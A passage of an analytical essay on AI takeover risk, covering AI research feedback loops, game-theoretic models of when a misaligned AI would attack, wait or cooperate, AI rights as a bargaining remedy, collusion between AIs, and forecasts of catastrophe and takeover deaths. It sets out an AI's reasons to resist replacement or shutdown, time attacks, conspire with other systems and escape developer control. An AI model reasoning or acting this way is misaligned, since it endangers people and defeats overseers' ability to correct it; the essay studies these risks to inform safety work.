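- Researchers find a way to train models 1% more efficiently. This raises the index by about 0.065 points.
- The better model increases the amount of research that gets done.
- About 1% more research produces another 1% gain in efficiency.

The loop sustains itself if a 0.065-point gain in ability increases research by at least 1%, or about 15% for each full point. Below that level, each gain leads to a smaller one.

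Claude Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. In an Anthropic survey, the company's engineers said that a recent Claude model made them four times as productive. That is a compounded gain of 9% per point, so Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining. They think the fourfold figure is too high, but that the gain per point is rising.

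The answer changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Assumption about the 16 points | Extra research per point |
|---|---|
| Engineers became 4 times as productive | 9% |
| They became twice as productive, the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers | 4% |
| They became 4 times as productive, but salaries are only a third of research costs | 3% |
| They became 4 times as productive, and half of that (one doubling) came in the last 4 points | 19% at present |

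The 15% threshold is no more certain. It assumes that training efficiency triples each year, but Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that it grows tenfold. If the tenfold estimate is right and nothing else changes, the threshold drops to about 7%, and the loop would already be sustaining itself. If research effort has also been growing faster than they assume, the threshold goes back up. The calculation is useful because it shows which numbers matter, but AI companies would have to publish much better data before anyone could rely on the answer.

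Other evidence is mixed. Anthropic compared its models with its researchers at choosing what to do next in AI research, and the models' choices won 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. OpenAI said the share of its research computing used for AI coding grew 100-fold in six months. But testing new methods may require ever larger experiments, and chips, electricity and money are all limited. Local opposition helped cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

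AI might not stay at human level for long, even without a self-sustaining loop. If training compute keeps growing four- to fivefold a year and efficiency triples each year, the index would rise by 16 to 18 points a year, about the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. Nobody knows how far above human level a system would have to be before people couldn't cope with it. If the gap were 30 to 50 points, progress at that rate would take roughly two to three years to close it.

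### How much of that time is useful

AI will probably speed up alignment research less than research that makes AI more capable. If it sped up both equally, a shorter period wouldn't matter so much. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to speed up work first in areas where a computer can check the results, such as software and mathematics. A computer can check whether a change raises a benchmark score much more easily than it can check whether a system is hiding something.

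Alignment experiments may also become slower. Chen and colleagues could try hundreds of ideas because each training run took about half an hour. They warn that some faults may appear only after an agent has been working for days, and that researchers may need many such runs to see them. If each test took a month and depended on the result of the last, two years would allow 24 tests. If AI tripled the pace of general progress, two years' advance in ability would take eight months, which would allow only eight tests, however many copies of the AI were available to run them.

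The weakness that Kirgis and colleagues found could give people more time. If making AI much more capable also requires good judgement about open questions, agents without that judgement will be slower at capabilities research too. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier AI development requires such judgement and how much consists of improving a known score. If it is mostly improving a known score, AI could move past human level while its alignment research was still poor.

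People also have some choice about how long the period lasts. A company with human-level AI could put most copies of the AI to work on safety and delay training a successor, if it was willing to fall behind its rivals.

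## Would a misaligned AI fight, bargain or wait?

A company that puts a misaligned system to work on safety is betting that the system would rather work than rebel. This could be true, since many people work for employers whose goals they dislike. Whether a system attacks depends on its chance of winning, what it would get by behaving, and how long it expects to be around.

### A simple choice

Suppose a successful attack is worth 1 to the system, and a failed attack is worth 0 because people then shut the system down. The attack succeeds with probability *p*, and cooperating with people is worth *d*, which lies between 0 and 1. A risk-neutral system, which judges options only by their average payoff, attacks only if *p* is greater than *d*.

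With *p* = 0.1 and *d* = 0.2, the system cooperates. It would still prefer to have everything, but a 10% chance of everything is worth less than what it already gets.

A misaligned AI has more reason to wait if waiting would raise its chance of success. But if the developer is about to replace it with a system that has different goals, it has little to gain from cooperating or waiting, because its successor won't continue its projects and it probably won't be running when a better opportunity comes.

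| Situation | Attack now | Cooperate for good | Wait, then attack | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing will change | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | Cooperate |
| Its chance of success will rise to 50%, and it is 80% likely to be running then | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | Wait |
| The same, but with a successor due, it is only 10% likely to be running then | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Attack now |

The system in the last row attacks even though it will probably fail, because it has so little to lose. If the successor shared most of its goals, the system would have no reason to hurry.

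A cautious system would need better odds. Suppose *d* is a share of the world's resources, and the system values resources by their square root, so each additional unit matters less to it. Then 5% of the world's resources is worth 0.22 to the system and a 10% chance of getting all of them is worth 0.1, so it would cooperate even in the last row.

The model covers only systems that have lasting goals and weigh their options, so it doesn't fit the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Systems can also misjudge their chances. In the first row, a system that thinks it has a 30% chance of success will attack even if its real chance is 10%.

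### Would it leave people alone?

One hopeful argument is that a misaligned AGI would most likely cooperate with people, avoid them or ignore them. It draws on biology, where creatures with conflicting interests rarely wipe each other out. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves wander near their young, probably because the wolves keep other predators away. The wolves don't eat the young, because the monkeys help them find rodents. People could kill far more jellyfish than they do, but swimming somewhere else is easier. Hardly anyone thinks about plankton. On this view, greater ability wouldn't make an AGI more dangerous on balance, because it would make cooperation and avoidance easier as well as killing.

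The last step is the weakest. Ability may make fighting, bargaining and waiting all easier, but not necessarily by the same amount. Many of the peaceful relationships on the list are also between species that hardly ever meet, such as people and jellyfish. A misaligned AI and its developer would be competing for the same chips, and the developer would own the computers the AI runs on and might try to retrain it. People have driven many species extinct without any hostility because they wanted the same land.

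The argument also uses a low standard for peace, since it is meant to show only that AI wouldn't exterminate or subjugate humanity. Its examples of a stable balance include rival criminal gangs, and people and mosquitoes, even though people kill enormous numbers of mosquitoes. If relations between people and AIs were like those between rival gangs, the harm would be widespread.

Even so, the case for cooperation is stronger for human-level AI than for superintelligence, because a human-level AI is more likely to need people for practical work such as repairing power stations.

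### Why both sides might attack

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Salib and the philosopher Goldstein are less hopeful about what would happen by default. They focus on AI of roughly human ability because, they argue, much weaker systems can't win a fight and much stronger ones may have no reason to bargain.

They model the conflict as a game in which people and AIs each choose whether to attack or ignore the other side. "Attack" means anything that stops the other side from pursuing its goals for good. For people, that includes switching an AI off or retraining it, which companies do to faulty software all the time. Higher numbers are better:

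| | People attack | People ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | AI 1,000, people 1,000 | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI ignores people | AI 0, people 5,000 | AI 3,000, people 3,000 |

The AI and people each get more by attacking, whatever the other does. So both attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 if neither had attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side's best move leaves both worse off.

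Companies have a strong reason to replace a misaligned AI before it acts. If a system shares 40% of its owner's goals, a replacement that shares 80% is much more valuable. The company would get most of the benefit, while everyone would share the risk that the old system fights back. Threatening to punish the AI wouldn't help, because it already expects to be shut down.

Salib and Goldstein accept that some of their conclusions depend on the payoffs they chose. The 5,000 they assign to a surprise attack looks too high for many human-level systems, which could easily fail even against people who weren't expecting an attack. If a surprise attack were worth only 2,000 to the AI on average, it would prefer peace as long as it expected people to leave it alone. But it would still attack if it expected a shutdown, because attacking would then be worth 1,000 and not attacking would be worth nothing.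 So the danger depends heavily on what the AI expects its developer to do.

### Paying an AI to behave

The obvious remedy is to promise not to delete the AI. In Salib and Goldstein's model, people could make the AI work for them but treat it well enough that obeying is worth 1,500 to it, compared with 1,000 for fighting. People would then get 3,500, compared with 3,000 for ignoring it.

This peace is fragile. If a surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would have only 3,999 to share. They would need more than 4,000, because they must give the AI more than 1,000 and keep more than 3,000. People would also only lose by keeping their promise, so the AI has good reason to expect them to break it.

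Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs the rights that companies already have to make contracts, own property, and sue people who harm them. An AI could then design a vaccine, for example, in return for computing time to use for its own goals. A single contract not to fight couldn't be enforced, because the winner of a war wouldn't leave a court in which the loser could sue. But courts can enforce small contracts, and each one leaves both sides better off.

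In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each has gained 5,001, more than the 5,000 from a surprise attack. Attacking would end the trade, so both sides do better by continuing.

This depends on the AI expecting to be around for all those trades. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting (valuing later gains less) and say that including it would generally just require more trades. But if the AI is likely enough to be replaced, no number of trades is enough. Suppose each trade carries a 1-in-1,000 chance that the company replaces the AI. The AI can then expect only 1,000 trades, worth 3,000, however long it is willing to continue. Trade beats attack only if the risk of replacement is below about 1 in 1,667 per trade. The company would therefore have to keep a system that it would much rather replace, which makes these rights a greater burden on people than the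 model suggests.

Peace also depends on trust, because even with trade, each side should attack if it is sure that the other will. Even if lasting trade were worth 6,000 to the AI, it should attack whenever it thinks people are more likely than not to attack.

People must also have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think they could, even if AI became better than them at every job. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour should pay an accountant $300 to do her tax return, even if she could do it herself in half an hour, because she could earn $500 in that time. Similarly, an AI short of chips might pay people for any work that would otherwise use chip time, but an AI short of energy might not, because people need energy too.

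With human-level AGI, people wouldn't need such a subtle advantage, because they can do physical work and it can't. The AI might have more trouble finding customers. A company is unlikely to pay one system for work that another does for the price of electricity, unless the paid system is more trustworthy or much better.

Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less religious violence. In an experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But Britain and Germany traded heavily with each other before they went to war in 1914, so trade makes war less attractive but doesn't rule it out.

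### What could break the deal

A legislature could give AIs property and later take it away. An AI also can't easily tell a real offer from a test, because developers often put systems in invented situations to see how they behave. A company that wants an AI to believe its promises should probably avoid making false ones in tests. This would make dishonest systems harder to catch, since false scenarios are among the best ways to expose them.

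People would have just as much trouble trusting the AI. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2025) applies a standard theory of war to AGI with broadly human abilities. The theory explains why two sides would fight when they could divide the prize in advance and avoid the damage. Goldstein thinks two of the usual reasons are especially likely here. The sides could misjudge each other's strength, or they could be unable to make promises that the other believes. AI abilities are hard to measure, and people can't reliably tell what is happening inside these systems.

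In an example from Salib and Goldstein's article, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning, so each can expect 40% from fighting. Any division that gives both sides more than 40% is better for both than war. But if each side believes it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects 56%. Together they expect 112%, so no division will satisfy them both.

The same sum shows how people's bargaining position worsens as AI gets stronger:

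| AI's chance of winning a war | Smallest share the AI would accept | Largest share people would give up |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 28% |
| 50% | 40% | 60% |
| 90% | 72% | 92% |

While the AI has only a 10% chance of winning, people could keep the peace by conceding fairly little. But suppose they expect its chance to rise to 90%. Any later deal would then leave them with at most 28% of what is at stake, whereas fighting now would give them 72% on average. The AI can work this out too, so it has reason to doubt that people will honour an early deal. Historians have used the same logic to explain wars between established and rising powers.

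If AI stayed at human level for many years, this problem would be much smaller. Partly for this reason, Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs the right to improve or copy themselves. They would also require AIs to disclose how they use their computing power, and fine them heavily for gaining power in secret. These fines could work because an AI that owns property could lose it.

AIs might also bargain with each other and leave people out. Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* lists things they might negotiate over, including computing power and the specification of a successor that they train together. Suppose two systems each have a 10% chance of success if they rebel alone but a 60% chance together, and would split the winnings equally. If the total winnings are worth 1, rebelling together is worth 0.3 to each. Cooperating with people for a payoff of 0.2 would then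 be better than rebelling alone but worse than rebelling together. People could respond by offering one system 0.35 to expose the plot. It should accept, and each system would have to worry that the other had already done so.

Finally, rights could make an AI more dangerous, because a bank account would solve one of the main problems of surviving outside its developer's control. Salib and Goldstein reply that without rights, conflict with such an AI is practically certain anyway, so rights could only prevent or delay it. But that certainty depends on the payoffs they assume. The system with *p* = 0.1 and *d* = 0.2 would have cooperated without rights. If property rights raised *d* to 0.25 but *p* to 0.3, it would attack. Rights reduce the danger only if they make cooperation more attractive without making an attack much more likely to succeed.

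A more modest deal seems better for now. A developer could offer computing time or another reward to any system that admits it has unintended goals. A weak system might accept, since it has little chance of getting more by force. The offer would give the system little power, and people would learn about the problem early. The deal still depends on the system believing the offer, and a system might invent a confession to get the reward.

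### Early and clumsy, or late and quiet

In Cold Takes, Karnofsky expects misaligned AIs to mostly avoid isolated, hopeless attacks and wait until they see a chance to win together, like a population on the verge of revolution. He expects scattered incidents before then, but too few to make the world stop using AI. This matches the second row of the first table, where the system's chance of success is rising and it expects to still be running.

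A misaligned AI might act early because it expects to be replaced. Companies replace their models regularly, and each new one may have different goals or be better aligned. The AI might also fear a more capable successor that neither it nor its makers could control. It would then have reason to attack as soon as it had a reasonable chance of success. Salib and Goldstein think humans and AIs both have a strong reason to strike first, though an AI could still gain by taking time to plan if it was sure humans wouldn't act before it did.

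Which prediction is right depends on how quickly a system's chances improve compared with its risk of replacement. If its chance of success doubles each year, waiting a year is worthwhile only if it is more than 50% likely to avoid replacement during that year. A model that a company plans to retire in six months therefore has more reason to act soon than one that runs half the world's hospitals, which would be much harder to replace.

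These predictions imply very different harm before any takeover:

- If systems wait, people might see very little deliberate harm for years. Accidents, reward hacking and bad work would continue, but the first serious attempt could also be the worst. A fall in the number of incidents would be weak evidence of safety.
- If systems act early, people would see many attempts, most of which would fail. The damage could range from a few stolen passwords to a cyberattack costing billions of dollars, because a failed attempt to take over can still do a great deal of harm.

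Misaligned human-level systems are unlikely to all stay quiet, because they make mistakes and there could be many of them. If a million copies each decided separately when to act, and one in 100,000 acted too early, there would be ten premature attempts. Each attempt would alert people and make success harder for the remaining copies.

The 2026 incidents show that AI agents will attack when it helps with a task. The attacks were clumsy and early, but the agents at Hugging Face weren't trying to gain lasting power, so the incidents are very weak evidence of what a system willing to wait would do.

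### Would people learn from a failed attempt?

Early attempts are good news only if people respond to them. Suppose ten misaligned systems each make one attempt, one after another, with a 10% chance of success each time. If people keep running such systems after every failure, the chance that one of the ten succeeds is 65%. If each failure has a 50% chance of persuading people to stop, it falls to 18%. If the first failure always persuades them, it is 10%.

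People sometimes learn this way, but often not from the first warning. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and killed 189 people, regulators let the other planes keep flying until a second crash killed 157 in March 2019. Governments can also act fairly quickly after a scandal. The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which tightened the rules on company accounts, less than eight months after the energy company Enron went bankrupt.

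The response to the Hugging Face breach was quick but mostly voluntary. In September 2026, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI, as Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*. Later that month, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents with China. OpenAI asked for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. Several companies paused or delayed work on their models.

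President Trump was reluctant to regulate AI. By mid-September he had rejected guardrails, saying that the only one AI needed was a strong and smart president. On September 29 he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* notes that the accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court. Trump also vowed that day never to "stifle" AI. On October 4 he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported. The next day, New York's city council heard warnings from current and recently departed employees of AI companies.

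Other governments didn't do much more. The British government's September update on AI policy listed no bill on the most advanced AI, and a parliamentary committee called for one a week later. New York State's RAISE Act, which is binding, takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the state finalised it months before the breach.

An external auditor could help a lot, particularly one who can see what a company's agents do inside its own systems. An outsider with less interest in finishing the test might have objected when OpenAI's staff let it continue in June. But a company can leave a voluntary accord when staying in it becomes a burden, much as Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause.

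The breach did limited damage and killed nobody, and Clayton was appointed less than three months later, so the weak response doesn't show that governments would respond weakly to something worse. A cyberattack that shut hospitals for a week would probably produce binding rules much faster. The response is more worrying as a sign of how governments would handle small incidents, which are the only kind people would see if misaligned systems mostly waited.

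A failed attempt might also be hard to recognise, since people still disagree about whether the July agents were "rogue". If a system tried to seize a data centre and failed, its developer would have good commercial reasons to blame a badly designed test. The developer might then train the next model until the behaviour disappeared, which could produce a model that had only learned to wait.

Even a strong response to one system's attack could backfire. If people threatened to shut down every similar system, those systems would have less to gain from cooperating, which lowers *d* in the choice model. Tighter security would make their attacks less likely to succeed, which lowers *p*. The response prevents attacks only if *p* ends up below *d*. So people should improve security before they announce a mass shutdown, and should keep offering something to systems that cooperate.

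## How likely each outcome is thought to be

In 2021, Joseph Carlsmith estimated the probability of each step from building powerful AI to losing control of the future. He had to guess many things, including how people would respond to failed attempts by AI to gain power. His estimates are old, but they are still the best worked example because he gives separate figures for great damage and for permanent disempowerment, while most other forecasters give figures only for the very worst outcomes.

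### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith considers AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand how power over people would help those plans succeed, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as hacking, persuasion or scientific research. He estimates how likely each step in a sequence is by 2070, assuming that all the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Estimate | Running total |
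|---|---|---|
| 1. It is possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that wouldn't seek power are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that together do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
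| 6. That is an existential catastrophe, a drastic loss in the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% |

On these numbers, the chance of more than $1 trillion of damage is 13.5%. In 60% of those cases, or 8.1% overall, the harm stops short of disempowerment.

Carlsmith compares $1 trillion in damage to about six Hurricane Katrinas, which he considers very different from the end of human control. He thinks failures might gradually become more serious, with AI systems stealing money or seizing infrastructure, and that people might contain each one and then pass laws or recall products. There are precedents for this. Accidents contributed to a large fall in the use of nuclear power in countries like the United States, and people have mostly held back from cloning humans. But he expects many warnings before the damage reaches $1 trillion, so by then people would already have failed to respond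 well enough, and he thinks the situation would look dire.

He briefly describes an outcome in between, where people can't remove a misaligned AI and end up sharing power with it. The AI might have so many back-up copies that people could only destroy them all by shutting down the internet. He doubts that this arrangement would be stable, because an AI with long-term goals would keep trying to gain power. This outcome doesn't fit well on the three-degree scale of loss of control, because people would have limited the harm but couldn't end it.

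In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, but his note doesn't revise the probabilities of the individual steps. He may therefore no longer believe his 2021 estimate that 60% of high-damage cases would stop short of disempowerment. If he had become certain of the first two steps and changed nothing else, the total would be 9.9% and the 60% would be unchanged. If the whole increase came from the fifth step, disempowerment, the probability of that step would have to be about 78%, and only 22% of high-damage cases would stop short of it.

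He never put much weight on the exact numbers. When he tried low and high values for every step, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. He also admits that the people he discusses AI risk with are heavily selected for worrying about it.

Some critics distrust any estimate built from many steps, because people are reluctant to call anything nearly certain, so adding steps tends to lower the result. Six steps at 90% each multiply to 53%. Carlsmith partly checked for this by rewriting his argument with three steps, which he put at 65%, 35% and 20%. These multiply to 4.6%, almost the same as his original estimate, though that estimate may have influenced the new figures.

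### Starting from a system that exists

Much of the reason that Carlsmith's total is low is that he isn't sure anyone will build these systems, or that they will be hard to make safe. Someone asking what a misaligned system would do can set those doubts aside and start from the fourth step:

- There is a 35% chance of less than $1 trillion of damage.
- There is a 39% chance of more than $1 trillion of damage without disempowerment.
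- There is a 26% chance of disempowerment.

So on Carlsmith's estimate, great damage short of disempowerment is the most likely outcome, by a small margin. The 35% covers damage below $1 trillion, which could still be serious, because $1 trillion is about 700 times the $1.4 billion line between a deviation and bounded loss of control. His estimate adds up the damage from all systems, unlike the three-degree scale, so thousands of smaller incidents could together reach his threshold.

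These percentages don't transfer directly to human-level AGI. Carlsmith says that his systems need not be "human-level AI". A system could qualify by being superhuman at hacking and persuasion but poor at most other work, while a human-level AGI might not qualify if it were only as good as an ordinary professional. AI with no superhuman skills would probably be less able to disempower everyone, so the 26% looks too high for it. But Carlsmith also allows for people regaining control after an early failure, and if they never do, all the estimates of harm should go up. It's hard to say which matters more, but the lack of superhuman skills mainly affects the chance of disempowerment, while a permanent loss of control also makes lesser harms more likely.

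### What surveys and forecasters have said

In August 2020, 75 AI safety and governance researchers answered a survey about how an existential catastrophe might come about. They had to assume that AI had already caused one, and then divide the probability between five scenarios and "other":

- A single hostile AI quickly becomes capable of dominating the world.
- Many AIs trained by accident to seek influence fail catastrophically once they are capable enough.
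- AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure, and people permanently lose some influence over the future.
- Developments in AI make a war between people much worse.
- People deliberately misuse AI.

The median probability was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios, and 20% for "other". Individual researchers disagreed a lot, even though the medians for the five scenarios were similar. For every scenario, at least one person gave a probability of 70% or more, while most respondents gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios. Respondents' median confidence in their own answers was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

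The survey is good evidence that specialists did not agree on how AI would go wrong. It does not measure how likely a catastrophe is, because respondents were asked to assume one, and it does not cover harms that people would recover from.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a 2022 forecasting tournament on the likelihood of catastrophe and extinction. The tournament brought together experts on subjects such as AI and nuclear weapons with superforecasters, people who have a good record of predicting events over short periods. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000.

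The median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. For catastrophes caused by AI, the median was 12% among AI experts and 2.1% among superforecasters. The superforecasters' median for extinction from AI was 0.38%. Based on those last two medians, superforecasters thought more than four-fifths of AI catastrophes would leave survivors, though this is a rough comparison because the medians may come from different people.

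The superforecasters' record is a weak reason to trust their forecasts for the next 78 years, because they earned it on questions about the next two years or less. The experts' forecasts are also open to doubt, because about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and half of the experts dropped out. Neither group persuaded the other, although the organisers offered money for good arguments.

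The wording of the question may also affect estimates a great deal. In the institute's survey of the public, respondents who were asked for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", gave estimates of the chance of extinction about a million times lower than those who were asked for percentages. One of the institute's employees expects the effect to be smaller for experts and superforecasters, who are more used to such questions. That is plausible, but even a tenfold effect would be as large as many of the differences people argue about.

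The tournament ended in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its figures, like those from Carlsmith and the 2020 survey, now mainly show what people thought before AI agents could do much.

### How many would die in a takeover

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs took over, about 50% of people alive at the time would die on average, with a 25% chance of extinction. By takeover he means that misaligned AIs gain effectively all power by means other than deals they mostly keep. He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative.

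His 25% comes from adding up three causes:

| Cause of extinction | Chance, given a takeover |
|---|---|
| AIs expand their industry until people can no longer live on Earth | 15% |
| AIs kill people to win power or keep it | 5% |
| AIs want people dead, or want to change them so much that it amounts to death | 4% |

These come to 24%, which he rounds up to 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die, which is another 26% of the population on average. Adding the 25% from extinction gives an expected death toll of roughly half the population.

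The estimate for industry depends on whether AIs would care about people at least slightly. Greenblatt thinks that sparing humanity would probably delay the AIs' expansion by less than a month and reduce the resources they could eventually reach by less than a billionth, so even a very weak reason to keep people alive might be enough. He gives an 85% chance that AIs would have such a reason and an 80% chance that it would be enough, which makes the combined chance about 70%. He then adjusts for other possibilities, including AIs that care a lot about people.

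Several readers thought this was too hopeful. One, commenting on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* on another forum, argued that an AI that slightly liked having people around might always find something it liked more, just as a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents buys only peaches rather than spending 1% of her money on apples. Greenblatt answered that he meant an AI willing to spend a tiny share of its resources on people, and that even people who care mostly about the total good wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. Another reader put the chance that an AI would care even slightly at no more than 10–15%. If we use 12.5% in place of Greenblatt's 85%, his 70% falls to 10%.

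This dispute matters much less for human-level AI, which would still depend on people and couldn't cover the planet with its own industry. The remaining danger is mostly that AIs would kill people in the course of gaining power. Greenblatt expects this to kill about a quarter of humanity on average, if industry doesn't cause extinction first. He thinks a high death toll is more likely if the AIs are weaker, because they would be less sure of winning without killing people. Failed attempts could also kill many people, and if there are many rogue AIs, it is more likely that one of them would benefit from a pandemic.

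A human-level AI would therefore be less likely to succeed than a superintelligence, but its attempt might kill more people. But an AI that needed human workers would have some reason to spare people, and Greenblatt accepts that killing fewer might help it keep allies.

An average of 50% of people dying could mean that half of humanity is certain to die, or that there is an even chance of everyone dying and nobody dying. A commenter on the earlier post *But why would the AI kill us?* thought the chance of billions of deaths in a takeover was "more like a 50% than a 99% chance". This is the probability of an event, whereas Greenblatt's similar number is an average share of the population.

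### Why the figures don't line up

All these estimates are about AI and disaster, but hardly any two answer the same question.

| Who, and when | What the question assumes | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2021 | Nothing | Over $1 trillion of damage by 2070 | 13.5% |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | Nothing | Permanent disempowerment by 2070 | 5.4% |
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | Nothing | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 12% |
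| Superforecasters, 2022 | Nothing | AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 2.1% |
| Greenblatt, 2025 | AIs have taken over | Extinction within 300 years | 25% |
| Safety researchers, 2020 | AI has caused an existential catastrophe | Each of five scenarios | 10–12.5% |

Greenblatt's 25% is less pessimistic than it looks next to Carlsmith's 5.4%, because it assumes that an event Carlsmith thought unlikely has already happened. Multiplying the two gives a 1.4% chance of extinction, which is closer than either figure to the superforecasters' 0.38%. However, this calculation combines one person's view from 2021 with another's from 2025.

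Two people can also give the same overall probability of catastrophe but disagree sharply about how likely a misaligned system would be to cause one. Suppose Anna thinks there is a 10% chance that anyone builds such a system this century, and a 10% chance of catastrophe if they do. Ben is certain that someone will build one, but thinks it has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. Both would answer 1% in a survey, but if the system already existed, Anna would put the risk at 10% and Ben would still put it at 1%.

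Sources also define "catastrophe" differently. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports on a 2023 project with 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. It counts some falls in population and very low self-reported well-being as existential catastrophes, along with extinction. Carlsmith would count a fall in population or low well-being only if it drastically reduced the value of humanity's future. A pandemic followed by a full recovery might qualify under the first definition but not the second.

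Surveys often leave the AI undefined. AI Impacts regularly surveys AI researchers about the future. One respondent, the machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven, told Scientific American for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the scenarios weren't clear about what the AI could do or when, and that the survey didn't specify how extinction would happen. Katja Grace, who leads the research, replied that it's important to know whether most AI researchers think existential risk is a concern. That is worth knowing, but van Erven's complaint matters a lot for human-level AI, because a researcher who answers 5% may be thinking of a far more capable system.

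The biggest gap in these forecasts is at the lower end of severity. None of them includes a probability for harm between $1.4 billion and $1 trillion, where much of the harm from human-level AI could plausibly fall. To count in any row of the table, an event has to do at least $1 trillion of damage, kill about 800 million people or do something worse. Twenty cyberattacks as costly as NotPetya would reach only a fifth of Carlsmith's threshold and wouldn't count at all in most of these forecasts. An attack that killed 80 million people wouldn't count as a catastrophe in the tournament.

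### Where the arguments part

People would still disagree if they were asked identical questions. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) looks for the sources of disagreement in what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form interview show, have said about AI since 2018. The researchers used language models to break the guests' arguments into premises and sort these into current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. They then compared 9,182 pairs of arguments about existential risk, each with an optimistic argument and a pessimistic one from a different speaker, and looked for disagreements that would remain even if the two speakers settled all their others.

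| Kind of premise | Share of these root disagreements | Share expected from how often speakers use it |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Current facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

The few remaining disagreements are about definitions. Optimists and pessimists mostly disagree about what AI will be able to do and what the consequences would be. They discuss present facts a great deal but rarely disagree about them.

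The podcast's host chooses his guests, so they aren't a sample of experts in general. For three-quarters of the conclusions, the language models also had to guess at premises that speakers left unstated. Values are especially easy to leave unstated, and the models may have missed some. But Koçak and colleagues note that an earlier project, in which opposing experts worked together for months, also traced the dispute to disagreements about forecasts and causes and found little moral conflict.

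Disagreements about causes have large effects because they multiply. Take two people who accept Carlsmith's first two steps and his last one, and differ only on the three in the middle:

| | Sceptic | Worrier |
|---|---|---|
| Step 3: safe systems are much harder to build | 10% | 80% |
| Step 4: over $1 trillion of damage | 30% | 90% |
| Step 5: the damage grows into disempowerment | 10% | 80% |
| Resulting chance of existential catastrophe | 0.15% | 28% |
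| Share of high-damage cases that stop short of disempowerment | 90% | 20% |

Their totals differ by a factor of almost 200, though none of their individual estimates differ by more than a factor of eight. Someone who heard only the totals might think one of them was being unreasonable.

Koçak and colleagues compare Yann LeCun, who thinks the dangers are manageable, with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible. Both find extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people with good AI can recover from the failures of bad AI. LeCun expects everyone to have an AI assistant that blocks manipulation the way a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy says that we get no second chance with existential risks, unlike with ordinary failures of computer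 security.

Both arguments change when the AI is only human-level. Yampolskiy's argument is strong when the harm is extinction, but it doesn't apply to a cyberattack that costs $10 billion, because people could rebuild and try again. LeCun's assistants would be a poor defence if they ran on the misaligned model.

The most common pessimistic argument in the study is that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for people, and the most common optimistic reply is that there is no credible path to superintelligence soon. If the optimists are right, AI might stay at human level for decades, and we would still need to know how much damage it could do in that time. Much of the best-known debate therefore doesn't address that question.

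Experts may also disagree because some of them haven't studied the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many people who are highly skilled in machine learning have had limited exposure to the main ideas of AI safety. Reading about these ideas wouldn't necessarily make them more worried. People who already find the subject alarming are more likely to study it, so concern could be part of the reason specialists became experts.

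More evidence might narrow the gap, but perhaps not soon. In the 2022 tournament, the forecasters most and least worried about AI agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-term questions. If both sides expect much the same events over the next few years, those events won't show which side is right about the long run.

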